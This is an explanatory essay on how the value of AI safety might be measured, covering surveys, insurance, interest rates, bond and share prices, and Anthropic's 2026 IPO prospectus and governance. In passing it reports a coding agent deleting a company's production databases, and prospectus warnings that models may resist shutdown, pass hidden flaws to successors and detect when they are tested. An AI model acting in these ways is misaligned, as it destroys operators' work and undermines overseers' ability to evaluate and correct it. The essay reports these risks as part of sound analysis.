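A cautious analyst credits each household with the highest price in the table that it would accept. The 10% that would pay $200 count as $200, the next 20% as $100, the next 20% as $50, the next 20% as $10, and the remaining 30% as nothing. The average is $52 per household. With about 130 million US households, the agency is worth at least $6.8 billion a year by this method.

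A choice experiment breaks a product into features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to measure preferences between ethical principles for AI, and explains the theory behind it. People choose whichever option gives them the most satisfaction, so a researcher who observes enough choices can work out how much each feature contributes. If price is one of the features, the result can be converted into money:

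Willingness to pay for a feature = satisfaction from the feature / satisfaction lost per extra dollar of price

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applied this method to AI assistants. Each participant made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in three other features:

| What users would pay to avoid | Value per month |
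|---|---|
| **People reading their conversations** | $11.20 |
| **Sponsored content in answers** | $6.46 |
| **The company training models on their conversations** | $2.97 |

The experiment shows that people put a substantial value on how an AI company treats them, although participants named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices. But a company can sell these benefits to customers who choose to pay for them, while most of the harm in this section falls on people who have no such choice.

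*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) tested something closer to safety by letting participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. People who used AI personalisation tended to bid too much, but the average bid was close to the amount that theory recommends. The paper partly attributes the accurate average to how simple the choice was, since the label removed the risk entirely and participants could easily calculate what a leak would cost them. An AI safety programme cannot remove risk entirely, and people cannot easily calculate how much harm it prevents.

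Surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of harm from AI, whether everyday or catastrophic, seem to be very rare. This is a serious gap because the large willingness-to-pay figures in the economics of AI risk come from models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, a planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Nobody has asked the public whether they would accept that trade, and few people seem likely to vote for a 70% tax.

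Opinion polls are much more common, but they measure agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Neither survey mentioned a cost, and the gap between their results may not mean much because the groups and dates differ.

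Some later polls include a trade-off, which makes them better evidence. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But someone who would accept only a month's delay and someone who would accept ten years could give the same answer, so the 80% cannot be converted into an estimate of willingness to pay.

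### Reasons to distrust the answers

Economists have argued about contingent valuation for decades, especially since the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A survey for the state of Alaska estimated that American households would together pay about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill, although most would never visit the polluted coast. In 1993 a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that a carefully designed survey could give courts a starting point for assessing damage.

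**Insensitivity to scope** means that people give nearly the same answer for a small benefit as for a large one. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Critics of these surveys, such as Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, think people are expressing goodwill towards a cause, as they do when they give to charity, rather than valuing a particular amount of benefit.

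The problem would be severe for AI risk because the probabilities are so small. Suppose people would pay $50 to lower their risk of death, whatever the size of the reduction. The value they appear to place on a statistical life would then depend only on the reduction the researcher chose to describe. It would be $500,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and $50 million for a reduction of 1 in a million.

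Defenders reply that many later studies found higher values for larger benefits. They also dispute the bird study, because its participants were told that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so the three options may have seemed almost equally minor. A good survey can test for the problem by offering different groups benefits of different sizes, and use diagrams or familiar comparisons to explain small risks. These remedies would probably work better for everyday errors, which people have experienced, than for extinction.

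Different answers can also reflect moral views rather than confusion. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but he predicted that most people would say the opposite. Someone who counts only people alive now has a good reason to disagree with Parfit, because 99 times as many of them die in the first 99% of deaths as in the last 1%. If that person would pay little extra to prevent the last 1%, a survey should record that answer without correcting it.

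**Hypothetical bias** is people's tendency to say they would pay more than they actually would. Researchers measure it by asking one group what they would pay and another group to pay real money. A 2001 review of such experiments found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average, while a 2005 review found a median factor of 1.35. Dividing by these factors would reduce the agency's value in the example above from $6.8 billion a year to between about $2.3 billion and $5 billion.

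Researchers can reduce the bias by warning people about it, counting only those who say they are certain of their answer, or convincing participants that the survey will influence a real decision. The choice experiment on AI assistants also used hypothetical plans, so $11.20 a month may be more than users would really pay. Researchers can compare survey answers about an assistant's subscription price with real spending, but they can't do the same for answers about reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can buy a lower risk on their own.

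A factor of three is small compared with the disagreements over probability and effectiveness in the earlier sections, so a well-designed survey on everyday AI harms would be worth having even with these faults.

### Trust and self-government

Some losses still have no price after an analyst has counted incidents and surveyed the public, and they can matter even if nobody loses money. If people can no longer tell whether a recording of a politician is genuine, they may start to distrust real recordings too. If most people get their news from a few AI systems, small errors or biases in those systems could affect what a whole country debates.

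The argument for putting a monetary value on diffuse harms is that officials tend to treat harms without one as if they were zero. A rule to label AI-generated video would cost companies a known amount, and if its only measured benefit is less fraud, its costs may seem to exceed its benefits. Courts already set monetary values for damaged reputations, which also have no market price. Anyone who makes a rough estimate also has to give assumptions, which other people can check and dispute.

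The case against willingness-to-pay surveys is stronger here than it is for fraud or coding errors. Willingness to pay depends on income, so richer people's trust in elections would count for more than poorer people's, which conflicts with the idea of an equal vote. The wording of the question also matters more than usual. A person might pay only $100 a year to protect the right to vote but refuse any sum to give it up, and economics has no rule for deciding which answer measures the right's value. Surveys about misinformation have a further problem, because false information may already have misled the people asked to value accurate information.

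Officials can avoid choosing a price by working out how large the unpriced benefit would need to be to justify the cost. Suppose the labelling rule costs $500 million a year and prevents $300 million of fraud. Its other benefits must be worth at least $200 million a year to cover the rest of the cost, or about 61 cents for each of 330 million people. Officials can then decide whether more trustworthy video is worth that much, and explain their decision to voters. They still need evidence that labels make people better at recognising fakes, which an experiment can test.

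## What insurance, interest rates and share prices reveal

Insurers and investors lose money if they are wrong about AI risk, unlike people who answer a survey, so their prices seem a better guide to the value of AI safety. However, those prices include only the losses that fall on the people who trade at them, so they leave out losses to everyone else.

### How a premium rewards safety

Suppose a company buys $50 million of cover against errors by its AI system, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year. The insurer has to charge at least $1 million a year to break even, and testing that halves the chance of a claim lowers that minimum by $500,000. The premium also indicates how likely the insurer thinks a claim is, because an insurer that willingly sells this policy for $1 million must think the chance of a full claim is no higher than 2%.

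Shavell found that the discount depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Simulations can measure frequent mistakes fairly well, but they are much less informative about a failure that might happen once in a thousand years.

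Most AI cover doesn't work this way. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall under "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If the insurer never asks about AI, it can't reward care, so silent cover can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### AI cover and AI exclusions

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but the head of Testudo, a UK insurer of AI risks, told a reporter that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, a $50 million policy would cover 0.001% of the loss.

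Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on such a claim. Insurers also tend to write cyber policies with intruders in mind. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted its production databases in nine seconds using valid credentials. Nobody had broken in, so such a policy might not cover the loss.

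Other insurers are withdrawing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, and standard exclusions followed in January 2026. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* and AI Central's *The coverage gap* describe the main ones:

| | What the exclusion removes | Status |
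|---|---|---|
| **Verisk, which writes standard US policy forms** | Injury, property damage and advertising harm arising from generative AI | Optional for insurers since January 2026 |
| **W.R. Berkley** | Any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI | Berkley has introduced the wording |
| **AIG** | AI-related claims under standard liability policies | AIG asked for permission but said it had no immediate plans to use it |
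| **Hamilton Select** | Professional liability claims that involve the customer's use of generative AI | An add-on to its policies |

The withdrawal is far from complete. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that many traditional policies may still pay for losses involving AI, such as those from a vehicle accident or discrimination by a hiring tool. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if theirs imposes them. Very broad exclusions may also fail in court. If the wording would apply even to predictive text, a customer can argue that it is ambiguous, and courts resolve ambiguity against the insurer.

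An insurer that can't estimate a risk may refuse to cover it even if the risk is modest, so an exclusion doesn't prove that AI is very dangerous. An exclusion may also give a company a stronger reason to invest in safety than silent cover would, because the company bears the loss itself, up to its damage cap.

### When every claim arrives at once

Insurers can cope with large losses if they don't all happen together. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He worries about a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

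Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer needs little money in reserve. Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, so either all of them have the loss in a given year or none do. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it has to keep $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's annual cost rises by $500 million to $600 million, and it has to charge six times the expected claims to break even.

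The risk of a shared failure also weakens the financial incentive to be careful. A company that tests its own application thoroughly can't prevent a fault in the underlying model, so the insurer has little reason to give it a discount. Only the model's developer can reduce that risk, and the developer may not be the one buying the insurance.

Nuclear power had a similar problem, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under limits set in 2023 and 2024, a large nuclear plant must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large US reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer adds about $15 billion, for a total of about $15.5 billion. The operators' liability normally stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. No accident has yet drawn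 on the second layer.

The second layer is attractive for AI because it doesn't require an insurer to hold $15 billion in advance, and it gives each reactor owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five laboratories each pledged $10 billion, the pool would cover 1% of a $5 trillion loss. An AI disaster might also ruin the other laboratories just when they had to pay.

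The Act is less useful as a guide to the value of safety. Owners owe the same maximum contribution to the second layer for each large reactor, however well they run it, and no premium reflects losses above the cap. The US government relies on licensing and inspection to address those losses. Some AI industry officials want the government to cover their companies' largest liabilities too. If it did so without charging riskier companies more, it would remove a cost that might otherwise make them careful.

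### Why expected extinction could raise interest rates

Interest rates are useful because they depend on how people expect to live, not only on how they expect AI companies to perform. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

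People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have less reason as well. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The Ramsey formula from the discussion of discounting shows both effects if h, the yearly chance of extinction, is added to it:

r = ρ + h + ηg

As before, ρ is impatience, g is growth in consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 1%, η at 1, growth of 1% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 1% but the annual chance of extinction is 5%, the rate is about 7%.

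To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Over five-year periods, when forecasters raised their estimate of long-term growth by 1 percentage point, real rates typically rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. But changes in the forecasts explained no more than 10% of the changes in rates, so rates also depended on much else. The researchers planned a further test, using patents, to show that growth expectations cause the rise, but had not completed it in the 2023 version of the paper.

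Some evidence suggests that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but much more of it comes from individuals than from whole populations. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

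In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks this is good evidence that investors don't expect 30% growth soon, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in the same data.

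The method is even less sensitive to extinction risk. A 10% chance of extinction spread over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, so it would add about 0.35 points to the real rate. Jones's baseline risk of 1% over ten years would add 0.1 points. Nobody could detect a change that small, because long-term rates have risen by more than 3 points since the depths of the Covid pandemic for other reasons. Yet at $10 million per life, removing that 1% risk would be worth $34 trillion to Americans, so interest rates can look normal even when safety is extremely valuable.

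### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Even a large rise in interest rates would not show that investors feared extinction, because expecting prosperity could raise rates too. Companies also borrow heavily to build data centres, which can push rates up regardless of beliefs about extinction.

Interest rates might also fail to rise even when people expect transformative AI. Uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If AI brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable even as they get richer, so they will still want to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

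Inequality could have a larger effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free interest rate falls to almost zero. People's fortunes differ in this model, so the average growth rate is a poor guide to how much each person wants to save. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), concluded the opposite, that people would drive rates up by competing to accumulate wealth before AI arrived. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on what a model assumes about who gains from AI.

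Traders who correctly expect extinction also have little incentive to bet on it, because they can't collect any winnings afterwards. They can bet that bond prices will fall, but they benefit only if other investors become worried while there is still time to use the money.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields move when investors get news about AI. The latest version covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple argument predicts that yields should rise if a release makes explosive growth or extinction seem closer. But long-term US yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

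Andrews and Farboodi tested whether such falls could be due to chance. After allowing for the number of bonds they examined, they got a p-value of 0.039 in one test and 0.080 in another for the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. Neither test gave a statistically significant result over 30 days on each side. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

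If investors all faced the same future, the average fall would imply that each release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if investors thought both less likely each time a better model appeared. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations. For example, AI could make rich people richer, and they would then save more, or it could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

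Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds is one way to check whether extinction could explain the whole movement. Both are worthless if nobody is left to spend the money, so a change in extinction risk should affect their prices in the same proportion. But the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked bonds at longer maturities, so beliefs about extinction or the end of scarcity can't be the only cause.

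Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution. He studied 47 models, 23 of them "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and modify them. In the 15 days on either side of a release, yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models but rose by about as much for open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back.

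Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two papers cover different models and periods. A few dozen overlapping events may also be too few to settle it. Neither paper separates news about safety from news about capability, so neither can show what investors would pay for a safer model.

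### Disasters that leave survivors

The economist Robert Barro has used share prices to estimate what society would pay to remove rare disasters such as wars and depressions. He starts from the fact that shares have earned much more over the long run than safe government bonds. One explanation is that shares lose much of their value in a disaster, just when people most need the money, while safe bonds still pay. Investors will therefore hold shares only if the returns in ordinary years are high enough to make up for this risk.

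In a simple version of the model, the extra return on shares due to disasters is approximately:

Premium = p × b × [(1 − b)^(−η) − 1]

Here p is the yearly chance of a disaster, b is the share of consumption it destroys, and η is the same as in the Ramsey formula. If p is 2%, b is 40% and η is 4, a dollar is worth 7.7 times as much after the disaster as before it, and shares have to earn about 5.4 percentage points more a year than safe bonds.

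An analyst can estimate p and b roughly from history, take the premium from market prices, and solve for η, which measures how much people dislike large losses. The analyst can then calculate how much people should be willing to pay to avoid those losses. With the values above, they would give up about 2.3% of a year's consumption to remove that year's 2% risk, even though the average loss is only 0.8%. Barro's estimate is much larger because the disasters in his model can happen in any year and do lasting damage. In 2009 he estimated that removing them would be worth about 20% of GDP every year.

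This method could in principle apply to an AI disaster that made the survivors poorer, but it fails for extinction because, as Chow and colleagues put it, shares and bonds would both return −100%. Suppose that if humanity survives the year, a company's bond will be worth $100 and its share $150. Ignoring interest and other risks, a 10% chance of extinction reduces their prices to $90 and $135. Both fall by 10%, so the difference in returns from which Barro infers the cost of disasters doesn't change.

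Insurance against extinction has no market price that could reveal how likely extinction is. A policy that pays $1 trillion if everyone dies is worth nothing to its holder, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. People would pay far more to stay alive than they would for such a policy.

Interest rates can also fail to show fear of either kind of disaster. Fear of a depression makes people want safe bonds, which lowers rates, while fear of extinction makes them less willing to save, which raises rates. If AI increased both fears, rates might hardly move.

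### Share prices and harm to other people

Share prices are also hard to read as forecasts of AI risk. Faster growth may increase future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. High prices for AI shares may even reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people buy AI shares as insurance against a future where AI takes their income, which raises the shares' price. Chen explains that an AI system wrote all of the paper except the preface, so the model needs careful checking. The idea is plausible, though, and it means that AI shares can rise without investors being confident that AI will go well for everyone.

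An event study looks at a shorter period. Researchers estimate how a share would have moved given the rest of the market, and attribute any difference from its actual movement to the news. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake did almost no harm, but investors worried that Google would lose business to Microsoft. This is a single case, and Google also held an AI event that day, which may have disappointed investors.

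Larger studies have mostly examined the release of new models. Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction in the S&P 500 index or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined short periods around 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by others. In those periods, shares that tend to move with AI news outperformed shares that don't by a wider margin than usual, though a large part of the gap built up at other times. These results concern the release of better models, and investors may react quite differently to news of a safety failure.

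*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) relates more closely to safety. It uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about four types of AI risk. Only misinformation news was reliably linked to returns. The shares most positively exposed to surprises in this news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for other known risks. This is hard to interpret as a price for avoiding harm. Shares that do well when bad news arrives protect their owners, so investors should accept lower returns on them, but these shares earned higher returns. The effect also appears in data from before ChatGPT, so it may have little to do with today's AI systems.

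A share price reaction reflects only the loss to shareholders. Suppose an incident at a company worth $500 billion causes $20 billion of harm to other people, and investors expect the company to pay $1 billion of it. Its shares should fall by 0.2%. If they normally move by about 2% a day, a researcher would need around 400 similar incidents to distinguish that fall from chance. Even with enough data, the study would measure only the $1 billion loss and would miss the other $19 billion of harm. Unlisted developers, such as OpenAI at the time of the Hugging Face breach, have no daily share price to study.

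The share price reaction to a policy can also be the opposite of the policy's overall effect. A safety rule that costs AI companies $10 billion and saves the public $100 billion would make the companies' shares fall, so an analyst who judged the rule by share prices would reject it.

Investors may also lack the information to price some harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks described in the companies' filings to US securities regulators. The filings covered half of the matched incidents, and they covered system failures much more often than harms to society. The study suggests that companies eventually disclose such risks only where somebody can hold them to account. It does not establish whether the incidents missing from the filings cost the companies nothing or created financial risks that they had failed to disclose.

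## How Anthropic's share offering presented safety to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to possible investors, so Anthropic had to describe a danger to everyone in terms of its effect on shareholders. It presented safety as a reason for customers to buy, an expense, a source of lawsuits and bad publicity, and part of the company's purpose.

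### Ninety-three pages of risks

The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks when it listed in June. The page count is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to list everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

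The content is more unusual. Anthropic warns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It adds that models might resist being shut down and might pass on hidden flaws when they help build their successors. In a draft that Wang and Soni saw in September, the company also admitted that models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. This also makes it harder to tell how much its safety spending has achieved.

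The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the filing also covers diffuse harms, conceding that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood. In the filing, Anthropic also describes individual users as a route to business customers, because people who like its Claude models push for them at work. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to protect users than their subscriptions alone would give it, but only from harms that users notice.

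Anthropic usually concludes that an event could harm its business, whether the risk is catastrophic or diffuse. The widely quoted warnings include no probabilities or dollar amounts, so an investor cannot calculate an expected loss from them.

### A selling point and an expense

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, money spent on making models controllable both brings in revenue and protects the public. Anthropic's sales are compatible with this argument. The number of customers who bring in $100,000 or more a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring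 revenues*.

But growth can't show what customers were paying for, and Anthropic offered another explanation in its draft, attributing usage, and so revenue, to new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the public filing on his Substack, links slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Business customers may demand a minimum level of safety and then choose the most capable model. If so, safety spending above that minimum earns the company very little.

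The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said it competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. Anthropic also warned that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense" if a dangerous ability is discovered after release.

The draft gave no figure for safety spending, and shareholders need one to calculate a return. Press coverage of the October version details its revenue, losses and computing contracts but doesn't report a safety figure either. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's separate statement that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Six percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 is about $540 million, or 3% of revenue. If the July week was typical, the computing power for safety research cost less than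 this, because part of the $8.95 billion pays for serving customers. Salaries would be an additional cost.

### Lawsuits, insurance and other companies' accidents

Anthropic warns that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that it may not find adequate insurance. According to CBS News, the company also says that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. This matches what insurers say about the cover the largest AI companies want.

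Shareholders have more to lose when their company is worth more. In the worked example of the $5 trillion disaster, a company with $400 billion at stake rejected a $300 million measure that would have halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. If the disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, the same measure would bring its shareholders an expected gain of $750 million, so they should want it. They would still reject an equally effective measure that cost $1 billion, even though society's expected gain would be $2.5 billion.

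Victims of a disaster could collect much less than shareholders could lose. Most of the $1.5 trillion reflects investors' expectations of future growth, which would vanish in a disaster. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its share sales in November raised nearly $118 billion more before fees. Suppliers with long computing contracts might also claim part of that money.

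Anthropic also tells investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. The race models include the same shared risk. Anthropic's spending cannot prevent a breach at OpenAI, so Anthropic has a self-interested reason to share safety techniques with competitors and to support rules that bind all of them. But a rival's accident could also send worried customers to Anthropic, which would weaken that reason.

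### Who can put safety ahead of profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its directors must balance this purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

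Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, saves the company $600 million and saves the public $5 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would find it hard to justify the $400 million net loss to their shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can approve the safeguard but don't have to. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty, though shareholders with a large enough holding can.

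Anthropic acknowledged in its draft that its governance could produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. An investor who expects such decisions should pay less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that the legal form could lead some investors to discount the stock. If the decisions cost $400 million every year and the investor discounts at 10%, the company is worth $4 billion less, or about 22 cents on an $83 share. That difference would be too small to notice in daily trading, but some investors may fear larger sacrifices, such as a year without a new model.

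Votes are divided between five classes of shares:

| | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of ordinary votes in total |
| **Class F (a single share)** | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| **Class T (a single share)** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
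| **Class N** | Technology companies that invested privately | None on ordinary matters |
| **Class E** | Employees, mostly in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity | Special matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its share carries no right to profits. The Trust doesn't run the company, but it could replace directors who, for example, approved a reckless release. Its power to act against the founders is less clear. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

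The founders' majority lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. They can use it to protect a costly safety decision from impatient shareholders, but it also means that a pension fund invested across the whole market cannot outvote them if it wants more safety from Anthropic. Each founder has more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would therefore cost each of them about $200 million on paper.

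OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it by appointing its directors. Delaware's attorney general accepted this arrangement in 2025 on the condition that the directors consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. As written, this condition is stricter than Anthropic's three-way balance. However, unlike Anthropic's Trust, the foundation gains financially when the company's value rises, because it owns a large stake. Public investors have not yet put a price on OpenAI's structure because its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's listing after the Hugging Face breach.

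### What the share price can show

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The banks running the sale then bought extra shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

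| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| **19 November, first day of trading** | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| **25 November** | Fell as low as $73.85 |
| **27 November** | Closed at $91.88 |
| **30 November** | Closed at $106.45 |
| **4 December** | Closed at $126.00 |

The company's market value on 4 December was about $1.66 trillion. The earlier $1.5 trillion figure was "fully diluted", meaning it also counted shares that people have a right to receive later, so the two aren't directly comparable. At $126 a share, the fully diluted value would be nearly $2.3 trillion.

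The sale shows that a warning of existential risk doesn't stop investors from buying, but it cannot show what they would pay for safety, because a single price combines their hopes for growth with their fears of an accident. In a simple version:

Value of the company = (1 − q) × G

Here G is what the company would be worth if investors could rule out a disaster, and q is the chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. A value of $1.5 trillion fits either a G of $1.6 trillion with a q of about 6% or a G of $3 trillion with a q of 50%. Halving q would add $50 billion to the company's value in the first case and $750 billion in the second.

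Nobody can observe G, and estimates of it could easily differ this much. Anthropic suggests in the prospectus that its potential market is worth $40 trillion a year. A 1% share would be $400 billion, more than ten times the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Even if investors agreed on q, the price would still leave out the public's losses, and markets can't price extinction at all.

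The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November doesn't show how investors value safety, because other good news came out the same day. The shares rose by 15.9%, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value, after Amodei postponed training the next large model by at least six weeks to make it safer. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report, says that investors took the delay as a sign of strength, but it also lists Anthropic's inclusion in major share indexes and an analyst's forecast of strong revenue growth. AI shares in general were also recovering. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classifies the delay as neutral news and the index inclusion and revenue growth as positive. Nobody can separate the delay's effect on the price from the others, and the delay may even have lowered it.

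In September, after Amodei called for slower AI development across the industry, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value in two days, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Traders feared that a slowdown would reduce spending on chips, and shares recovered once Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. The episode is better evidence of how much chip sales matter to the index than of the value of safety.

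### Three readings of the filing

Anthropic's founders argue that commercial success serves safety. In their view, a company has to build the most advanced models to study their dangers, an argument that Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* already attributed to Anthropic in 2023. Those models need enormous computing power, which only investors and paying customers can fund. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that, on the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said that the offering made the company financially stronger and more determined "to do the right thing".

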